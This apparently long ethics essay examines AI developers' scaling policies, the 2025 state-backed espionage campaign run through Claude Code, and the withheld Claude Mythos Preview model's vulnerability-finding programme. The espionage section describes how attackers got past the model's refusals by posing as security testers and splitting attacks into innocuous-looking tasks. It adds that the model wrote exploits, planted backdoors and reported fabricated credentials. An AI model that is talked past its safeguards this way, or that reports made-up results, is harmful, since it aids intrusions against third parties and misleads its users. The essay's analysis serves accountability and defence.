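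OpenAI's thresholds are easier for outsiders to apply than Google DeepMind's definition, which depends on an estimate of expected harm that outsiders can hardly make. Someone who reads about the Linux attacks that GPT-6 Cyber developed can ask how many of the flaws were zero-days and how much human help the model had, and use the answers to judge how far it is from OpenAI's Critical threshold. Both firms want to sell their models, and their own employees decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

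Both firms also left themselves room to adjust if their rivals are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind presents its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that they will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI's clause is more demanding because the firm must also say publicly that it is making an adjustment.

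### What a revisable policy promises

The firms made these commitments voluntarily when they first published their policies, although some laws now require large developers to have such a policy. Each firm can also rewrite its own policy, so the policies may not bind the firms to anything.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise binds because it gives someone an assurance. Suppose Anna wants to be sure that Ben will drive her to hospital on Friday. Ben knows this and tells her he will, to reassure her, and they both understand that this is his aim. Even if he never used the word "promise", Ben must then drive her unless she releases him or he has some special justification.

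Scanlon also describes duties that apply when someone has created an expectation without promising anything. People must take care not to give others false expectations that could cause them significant loss. Someone who has done so, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough. If Ben merely let Anna believe he would drive her, he should at least tell her in time to book a taxi.

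A scaling policy that the firm may revise promises less than a fixed one, but it still creates some obligations. The firm has to follow the policy until it changes it, make any changes openly, and correct people who think the policy is firmer than it is, especially if they are making decisions on that basis. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the board approves any change after consulting the Trust, and the firm publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. So anyone relying on the old text may get no advance notice.

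Critics of version 3.0 said that Anthropic had broken an assurance. They said employees had told them that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some people had chosen jobs partly because of this assurance. The critics expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and tests over time, but thought that removing the commitment to pause was a different kind of change, because that commitment was the reason for having the policy. One of them argued that a firm hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

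Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended the change. He said the firm had always been free to revise the RSP and that the text had included an escape clause. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Karnofsky mainly argued that the old commitment had begun to do harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years, because nobody knew how to protect a model's weights against the most capable states. That put heavy pressure on staff to conclude that the threshold was still some way off. He did not think their judgements had been unreasonable, but a firm is not well placed to look for dangers if reporting one would ruin it. He preferred ambitious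 but achievable goals, and thought it more honest to change the policy early than to abandon it when following it would first hurt the firm.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had always doubted that the firm would pause. They still worried that other firms would weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

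Karnofsky's case for changing the policy is fairly strong. If keeping a promise would make the people it was meant to protect less safe, Scanlon would count that as a special justification for breaking it, and Anthropic gave people some warning by changing the policy before the commitment was needed. The two and a half years before the change are much harder to excuse. Anthropic benefited from its reputation as the company that would stop and, as Williams and Freund observe, failed to correct that impression. On Scanlon's account, this was a failure of due care even if nobody at the firm intended to mislead.

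The complaint is weaker for hacking. Anthropic had given a general assurance about catastrophic harm, but it had never said what it would do if a model became very good at finding zero-days. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said roughly what they would do, so they would be more to blame if they did something else.

### Whether the Mythos risk discussion was late

If a firm's main obligation is to follow its policy while that policy is in force, small breaches matter more than they seem to. The first dispute over a possible breach of version 3.0 began within weeks.

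The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For a model that only its staff used, Anthropic had to publish the discussion within 30 days if the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. By then some outside companies had already been using the model.

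Critics argued that giving the model to those companies, whose software much of the internet depends on, was a public deployment, and that the discussion was therefore due at once. The public could not use the model, which counts against calling this a public deployment. But Anthropic's system card cites the rule for newly released models as the reason for publishing the discussion, which suggests that the company regarded access for selected partners as a release of some kind. If so, it is hard to see why access for the first partners didn't count.

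The 30-day rule is less clear. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. Version 3.4 counts the 30 days from when the firm determines that a model poses a significant risk. It sets no deadline for that determination, so a firm that was slow to decide could delay publishing indefinitely.

Anthropic probably missed the first requirement, though there is no sign that the delay hurt anyone. The more important problem is that the policy covered models that only staff could use and models released to the public, but not models given to chosen partners. Giving a model to chosen partners is how a cautious firm is most likely to release one that is very good at hacking.

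The firm has admitted to other lapses. In a review of its first year under the RSP, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, but the missing techniques matter because a test that doesn't bring out everything a model can do will make it look safer than it is. Outsiders would probably never have learned of either lapse if the firm had not told them.

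### "If we don't, someone else will"

Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause is a version of an argument any AI firm can use. If a firm holds back a model that is good at hacking, the argument goes, a less careful rival will soon release one just as good, and attackers will get the ability anyway. The careful firm will also lose customers, and with them money for safety research and influence over other firms and governments. Holding back would therefore make the public no safer, and perhaps less safe. In the RSP, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

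The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone equally capable would otherwise take it. Glover judged actions largely by their results, so he could not simply reply that the work was wrong in itself. He accepted that the argument has some force when a replacement would do exactly the same harm. But he thought people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

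Glover also considered people who say that their contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they come back feeling guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the larger harm.

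Firms that defend each release by its marginal risk face a problem, because small increases add up. Suppose each of ten successive models lets criminals break into 3% more organisations than the one before. Every firm can truthfully say that its model adds little to what was already available, but together the ten releases raise the number of organisations broken into by 34%. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next one will look harmless.

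The scientist's version of the argument, that someone else would do the same thing anyway, is harder to answer, but with hacking the timing matters. If a rival is four months behind, a firm that holds back its model gives software makers up to four months to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The rival's later release does not undo those repairs. The argument is also weakest for the firm with the best hacking model, because no other firm can yet release one as capable. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle, since it promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but it doesn't apply that promise to hacking.

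Another reply to the argument that rivals will release anyway is that every firm can make it. If three firms each release a dangerous model because the other two are going to, all three predictions come true, but only because all three firms reasoned in the same way. Each might have preferred that everyone wait. The argument therefore can't justify what the firms do as a group. A single firm must still decide what to do if the others really won't wait, and it could reasonably offer to wait on condition that they do. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures is such an offer, although Anthropic would need good evidence of what happens inside rival companies, which have little reason to provide it.

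Karnofsky doubts that such offers would work now. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders as a chance to catch up. If he is right, those companies don't want everyone to wait, so no conditional promise will persuade them, and only a government could make them stop. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should then campaign harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. One critic objected instead that a careful company may not stay careful. A firm that does whatever its least careful rival does in order to keep up is no longer the careful one. Its safety research may still be worth something, but it can no longer cite its own caution as the reason the public should want it to stay in front.

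Anthropic's later actions also cast some doubt on the idea that a firm can't hold back alone. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the firm's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. The firm had found that its misuse classifiers were inadequate, and it also limited its own employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the safeguards were still inadequate in January. He called such delays costly and said the aim was to show other firms "by example that responsible practices are possible".

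Six weeks is a short time, and it is too early to know whether any rival will follow. But counting the decision on Mythos Preview, this was the second time in eight months that Anthropic had kept a model from the general public without waiting for its competitors. No firm may be able to promise to stop for years on its own. But Anthropic could probably make a smaller promise, such as not putting a model with strong hacking skills on general sale until its safeguards meet a standard it has already published. Judging by 2026, that is roughly what Anthropic already does.

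## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

Safeguards can also fail after a model is on sale. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. It had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

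The attackers knew what they were doing and lied to get the model's help, so if a user's crime can ever free a developer from responsibility, it should do so in this case.

### What Claude did and how Anthropic responded

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It explored the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and stepped in perhaps four to six times per operation, for example to approve an attack or decide which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

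Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming to work for a legitimate security company that was testing its clients' defences. They also divided each operation into small tasks that looked ordinary on their own. But they had to check Claude's results, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret.

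Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human team could have sent them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking and began building a system to detect such attacks earlier. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

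### Doubts about the account

Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose report names no victims and includes no logs. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs before believing Anthropic's account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Live Science reported in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that other specialists questioned how independently the model had worked. But Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that some respected experts accepted the warning and urged defenders to invest at once.

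Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and used the report to recommend AI for defence. It also made a large mistake about the attack's speed, first writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second and correcting this the next day. But Anthropic also disclosed in the report that its own safeguards had failed, that few intrusions succeeded, and that Claude made things up. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would probably have left those details out.

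The 80–90% figure is the weakest part of the account. It measures Claude's share of the work, which may be very different from how much Claude contributed to the attacks' success. People spent comparatively little time choosing the targets and building the system that directed Claude, but those steps may have mattered more. The ethical question does not depend on the exact figure, because even if Claude did only half the work, spies were still using Anthropic's computers to help them break into other people's networks.

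### Whether a deliberate crime breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of such cases in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name sets it out in three steps. First, a cause must be a condition without which the harm would not have happened. Second, since every event has countless such conditions, only free and informed human actions and abnormal coincidences count as causes, and the rest are background. Third, if another such action or coincidence comes between a person's act and the harm, that person's act also becomes background.

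Suppose a man places a bomb by a prison wall, knowing it will kill a guard on the other side, and lights the fuse. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual legal doctrine, the stranger caused the guard's death and the first man did not, even though he foresaw it.

On this view the spies caused the intrusions, and Anthropic's release of Claude was only a background condition. The spies can't pass the blame on to Claude, because only a human's free action breaks the chain of causation. Honoré defended the limit in an older article for the same encyclopedia, *Causation in the Law* (2005). Without it, he pointed out, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. People can regard their achievements and failures as their own only if others don't share in all of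 them.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the view that a free act always breaks the chain of causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains that, for him, the more a later act is to be expected, the less it relieves the earlier person of responsibility. He also thought that someone who drives another person to do what they would otherwise have resisted shares in the act, while a slight prompt leaves it mostly the other person's own. These two considerations conflict in Anthropic's case, because the firm could expect criminals to misuse Claude, and had described an earlier case that summer, but did nothing to make the spies want to spy.

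### Harms that a precaution should have prevented

Courts make an exception that matters more for AI firms. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who was alone in a customer's house went out to fetch wallpaper without locking the door, and a thief walked in and stole valuables. The decorator argued that the thief's free choice had caused the loss, but he had to pay. People lock doors to keep thieves out, so a thief's arrival was "the very thing" he should have guarded against.

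The victims of a hacking campaign usually have no contract with the AI firm, but the firm may still owe them a duty. In *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), the Court of Appeal described an earlier case in which a company had installed a security door badly. Years later a burglar broke in through it, and the company was liable to new owners who had never dealt with it. *Rushbond* itself concerned an architect who allegedly left the door of an empty cinema unlocked for an hour. The owner said that an intruder had got in and started a fire, and claimed about £6.5 million. The court did not decide whether the architect's firm was liable, but it allowed the claim to proceed because he had arguably made a secure building insecure.

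The exception is narrow, because English law imposes no general duty to prevent other people's crimes, even foreseeable ones. Courts are more likely to find a duty when someone has created or increased the risk, has taken on responsibility for the victim's safety, or has a special kind of control. In *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Reeves* (1999), for example, a prisoner known to be at risk of suicide hanged himself in a police cell. The police could not escape liability by arguing that he had chosen to do it, because their duty was to take reasonable steps to stop him.

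Parliament can also place more responsibility on whoever keeps something dangerous. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock. An unknown person, possibly a stranger, opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords still upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution. It later clarified that the decision had not set a general rule about causation. The result reflected the law's purpose of keeping rivers clean.

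These cases are about legal liability, but the reasoning behind *Stansbie* is also persuasive as ethics. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse attackers and monitors accounts because people like these spies exist. If it did either job carelessly, the spies' choice to attack does not excuse it. But the attack does not prove that Anthropic was careless. The decorator in *Stansbie* would have owed nothing if he had locked the door properly and the thief had picked the lock.

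It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had taken reasonable precautions against misuse. Anyone who wants help with hacking can claim to be a security tester, so a safeguard that can be bypassed with that claim alone is weak. Attacks split into innocent-looking pieces are much harder to catch. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it went unnoticed. The question of how strong safeguards must be became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

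### Degrees of complicity

Complicity comes in degrees, while asking whether someone caused a harm tends to produce a yes or a no. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that blame for contributing to someone else's wrong depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the contributor was for contributing, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Chiara Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book draws on emergency medical work in conflict zones, where aid workers sometimes have to deal with militias.

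Lepora and Goodin require only that a complicit person contributes voluntarily and either knows that the contribution helps the wrong or is culpably ignorant of this. The person doesn't have to want the wrong to happen. If only actual knowledge counted, a company with millions of users could avoid complicity by never looking at what its customers do.

Before Anthropic detected the campaign, it knew that some users would try to hack with Claude but not that these users were doing so. Expecting some customers to commit crimes does not make a firm complicit in each crime, or car makers would be complicit in bank robbers' getaways. Whether Anthropic was complicit at this stage therefore depends on whether it should have found the group sooner through reasonable monitoring. After it had identified an account as the attackers', every further request it served from that account would have been a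 knowing contribution.

Detection changes the importance of Claude's contribution less. Claude did a great deal of work, but that does not make it essential. Both before and after detection, hackers backed by a state could have used their own staff or another company's model, though probably more slowly or against fewer targets. This reduces the firm's share of blame without removing it. In their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin add that contributions also vary in how direct, reversible and frequent they are. Directness and frequency count against a firm that hosts a model, since its machines carry out thousands of separate steps. The firm can also stop at any moment, so it has little excuse for carrying on once it knows about the attack.

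Anthropic never shared the spies' purpose, and would not have shared it even if it had kept the accounts open for the money, since being indifferent to a crime is different from wanting it to succeed. This keeps a developer well short of the greatest blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reserves for those who knowingly and voluntarily make an essential contribution and share the aim. But a firm can be to blame without sharing the aim, just as a shop assistant would be for selling petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down a house.

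Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity in a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Anthropic defends releasing capable models in roughly this way, because defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from this campaign. That is a reasonable argument for offering Claude to the public if no narrower release would serve defenders as well. It does not justify continuing to serve an account after the firm has good evidence that the account belongs to an attacker.

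### Penetration-testing tools and hosted models

The spies wrote little malicious software and mostly had Claude run open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Penetration testers are security specialists whom an organisation hires to attack its systems and report what they find. Their tools are legal, and anyone can download the open-source ones. The tools' developers could foresee criminal use as well as Anthropic could, yet few people would blame them for this campaign.

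A password cracker needs an operator to choose its target and decide what to do with the result, and Claude made many of those decisions in this campaign. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* later described the campaign's hacking tools as relatively unsophisticated. The attackers' advantage came from using Claude, which Anthropic supplied, to run ordinary tools tirelessly.

The more important difference is that Anthropic handled every request the spies made, while a scanner's author, like a compiler's maker, cannot see or stop the people who use it. Anthropic therefore had a duty to look for misuse, which the scanner's author could not have done.

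A firm that gives up this control by publishing its model's files, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, has to justify the release fully when it publishes, because it cannot correct a mistake later. A firm that hosts its model can reasonably release it under more uncertainty, as long as it uses its control afterwards.

### Monitoring, cutting off and disclosing

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and this campaign shows why the loss is large. Each of the attackers' tasks looked innocent, so a firm that checked requests one at a time would have missed the pattern. To detect it, a firm has to keep records and connect requests across sessions and accounts. Those records also contain honest customers' trade secrets, personal problems and unrepaired software flaws, all of which a thief could learn by stealing them.

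Most of the people such a system flags will probably be innocent. Suppose 100 of a firm's million customers are attackers, and its monitoring catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,999 innocent customers, about 100 for every attacker. Many will be security professionals, because their legitimate work looks most like a crime. So a firm should not ban people or read their files based on one automated alert. It could let software do the first checks, have staff look only at accounts with several warning signs, delete other records quickly, and tell customers what it keeps. It could also watch more closely when an account sends several requests per second to probe other people's networks, since few private conversations look like that.

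Once a firm is confident that an account belongs to an attacker, it should normally cut the account off at once. Investigators might prefer to watch for a while to find other accounts or victims, but the firm would then be knowingly helping with the attack. Waiting is therefore defensible only if it protects more people than it harms and the firm warns the victims it can already identify. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by banning accounts as it found them.

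A ban stops the attackers from using the model, but it doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered. In this campaign Claude had created backdoors in some systems, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Warning the victims was therefore at least as urgent as closing the accounts. The firm may be the only party besides the attackers that knows about a break-in, and a victim that isn't told won't change its passwords or search for the intruder. Notifying victims "as appropriate" is too vague a standard. A firm should warn every organisation it has good reason to think was breached, unless the authorities have a specific reason to delay.

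The public needs less detail and can wait longer. Anthropic could fairly withhold the victims' names, and publishing the attackers' exact methods might have helped imitators. But it could have shown the logs in confidence to independent investigators and let them publish their conclusions, which would have answered Tentler's complaint without exposing anyone. Anthropic has continued to report misuse, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 for its September 2026 report, so independent investigators would now have much more to check.

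## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the general public. Its staff had found that the model could discover zero-days in widely used software and write exploits for them with very little human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only security work. It committed $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million for open-source software security.

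Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, so the decision has to be judged on how dangerous the model was and what a delay could achieve.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, used a simple method to search for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team ran many copies of the model on different files, beginning with those it had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded reports that were correct but unimportant.

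The model found flaws in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines over a network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to search overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's computer, and had a working exploit by morning.

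Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into partial footholds and combine these into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited a set of known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a standard test with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts.

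The test behind that result used only Firefox's engine for running web pages' code, without the sandbox that normally confines malicious code inside the browser. Almost all of the 181 successful attempts also relied on the same two flaws, so they were not 181 different attacks. Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two flaws. In all, it could exploit four of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

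Older tests had become too easy to measure the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set, on every attempt. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, it scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. The gain was much smaller than in the Firefox test, which suggests that Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits.

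The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against strong defences.

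Claude Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10.

### How many of the flaws were serious

Anthropic also said in April that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. This claim was harder to check because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Its main evidence was that security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%.

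Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from those 198 reports to thousands. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* added that the public didn't know how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. Both complaints were fair at the time.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave better figures on 22 May. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model exaggerated severity considerably more than the April sample had suggested. If the same share holds for the rest, the scan found about 3,900 serious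 flaws, still a large number for software that specialists had already examined.

The partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by then. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's number is more convincing than the total because Mozilla fixed the flaws it counted. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) later gave Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. This count came from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check either number.

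The security firm Aisle raised a different doubt by giving small public models the relevant pieces of code from flaws that Anthropic had described publicly. The models could recognise many of the same problems. This is good evidence that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code was not a rare ability in April, which lowers the marginal risk from that ability. But the models did not have to find the right piece of code in programs that can run to millions of lines. An attacker could cheaply show a small model every piece in turn, but even a low rate of false alarms would then produce thousands of false reports to sort through. Recognising a flaw also does not show that a small model can write the exploit, which was Anthropic's main concern.

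Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found that 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had come from Anthropic's work by November 2026, about 0.5% of all the entries published that year (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that software makers repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the programme. Most of the findings are also still secret, so the catalogue can't show how dangerous they are.

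On balance, the evidence is strong that Mythos Preview could write exploits far better than its predecessor, and the UK tests support this conclusion. The totals for serious flaws are much less certain.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic withheld the model mainly so that defenders could use it first and start on the backlog of flaws before attackers had anything similar. Carlini and colleagues compared the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a basic tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to benefit defenders more in the end too, because developers will catch flaws before they release their code. Until then, attackers might gain more if AI firms are careless about releases.

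Withholding the model resembles coordinated disclosure, and the ethical reasoning is the same. Publishing a vulnerability immediately informs attackers and defenders at the same time, which leaves users worse off because only the defenders have slow work to do in fixing it.

Unlike coordinated disclosure, Project Glasswing had no deadline. Under the usual disclosure convention, the finder publishes a flaw after 90 days, patched or not, which pressures makers who would rather do nothing. Anthropic said it would release models of this class generally once it had much stronger safeguards. That release would end the head start, as would a rival's release of a comparable model, whether or not anyone had repaired the flaws.

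A hypothetical example illustrates how much this matters. If the number of flaws the model can find is fixed, and defenders patch a fraction *r* of the remaining ones each month, the share still unpatched after *t* months is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table gives the share still unpatched by the time attackers get a comparable model.

| Patched each month | Unpatched after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
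|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |

If 10% of the remaining flaws are patched each month, attackers would find 53% of the flaws still open after a six-month delay and 28% after a year, compared with all of them if Anthropic had released the model in April. If patching is half as fast, a six-month delay achieves about as much as a three-month delay at the original speed. Anthropic can do little about when its rivals develop similar models, but it can help people patch faster, so its job also had to include helping with repairs.

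The percentages also overstate the protection a head start gives, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. Suppose a hospital's computers contain three of these flaws, and each independently has a 10% chance of being patched each month. The chance that all three have patches is only about 10% after six months and 37% after a year, and the hospital still has to install them. A head start can protect people reliably only if defenders begin with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software, which is a good reason to give the model first to organisations like browser makers. The calculation also leaves out new flaws in new code, and the possibility that attackers find some of the old ones without a comparable model.

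### Repairs by November 2026

By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports in May, or about 6%. If Anthropic had sent all 5,087 reports on 7 April, maintainers would have patched a little under 2% of the flaws a month, as in the bottom row of the table.

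Maintainers were probably faster than that, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November. Another 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms with nothing to fix. But the dashboard counts a patch once a maintainer releases it, and many users may not have installed it.

Partners that repair their own software seem to have moved faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within a release. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed to their fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The head start therefore probably helped Firefox users a lot, and much more than it helped people who rely on a small library maintained by one volunteer.

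There are too few people to check and patch the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic could not keep up with the checking either. In November its list contained 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and maintainers had received another 3,225 directly, which left more than 28,000 that no outsider had seen. The list is also a risk, because anyone who stole it would have a large supply of possible zero-days.

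### The duty to help repair

Reporting a software flaw is enough for a bystander, but an AI firm that reports thousands has a duty to do more, because it also develops and sells models that make such flaws easier to exploit. It knows how the model found each flaw, can often draft the patch, and has far more money than the volunteers who receive its reports. Two of the grounds for a duty that Miller distinguishes apply to the firm here, contribution to the danger and ability to help.

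Anthropic accepted some of this. It paid six security firms to check findings, included patches with its reports where it could, and worked with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort through the reports. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and a gradual shift from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered maintainers free periodic scans starting in October.

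The money still went mostly to finding flaws. The usage credits were worth $100 million, 25 times the $4 million for open-source security. Even if all of that $4 million had gone toward the 5,087 reports, it would have come to less than $800 per report. Partners could also spend credits on writing patches, but volunteer maintainers mainly lack time, which credits don't provide. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, so someone who understands the program has to read them.

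The free scans can burden the maintainers they are meant to help, because they send findings that nobody has checked. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers choose to join the service, which makes this more acceptable than sending unrequested reports. But if most of the findings are wrong, Anthropic has left volunteers to do its checking.

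Deadlines raise a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 software makers would have 30 days to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. Anthropic said that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so flaws no longer stay secret for three months. VulnCheck's count gives this some support. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, though some may duplicate Anthropic's own reports.

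If attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, users are safer knowing about it early, since they can switch off the affected feature or watch for intruders. Serious flaws also take two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days is reasonable for a maintainer with one report, but much less so for a maintainer with ten. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace before it sends a project many findings, and allow more time for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Those promises matter more than the number of days, and Anthropic had not been strict about the old limit. Some serious reports had passed 90 days without publication, and in November it gave those maintainers 30 more days.

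### Whether rivals caught up

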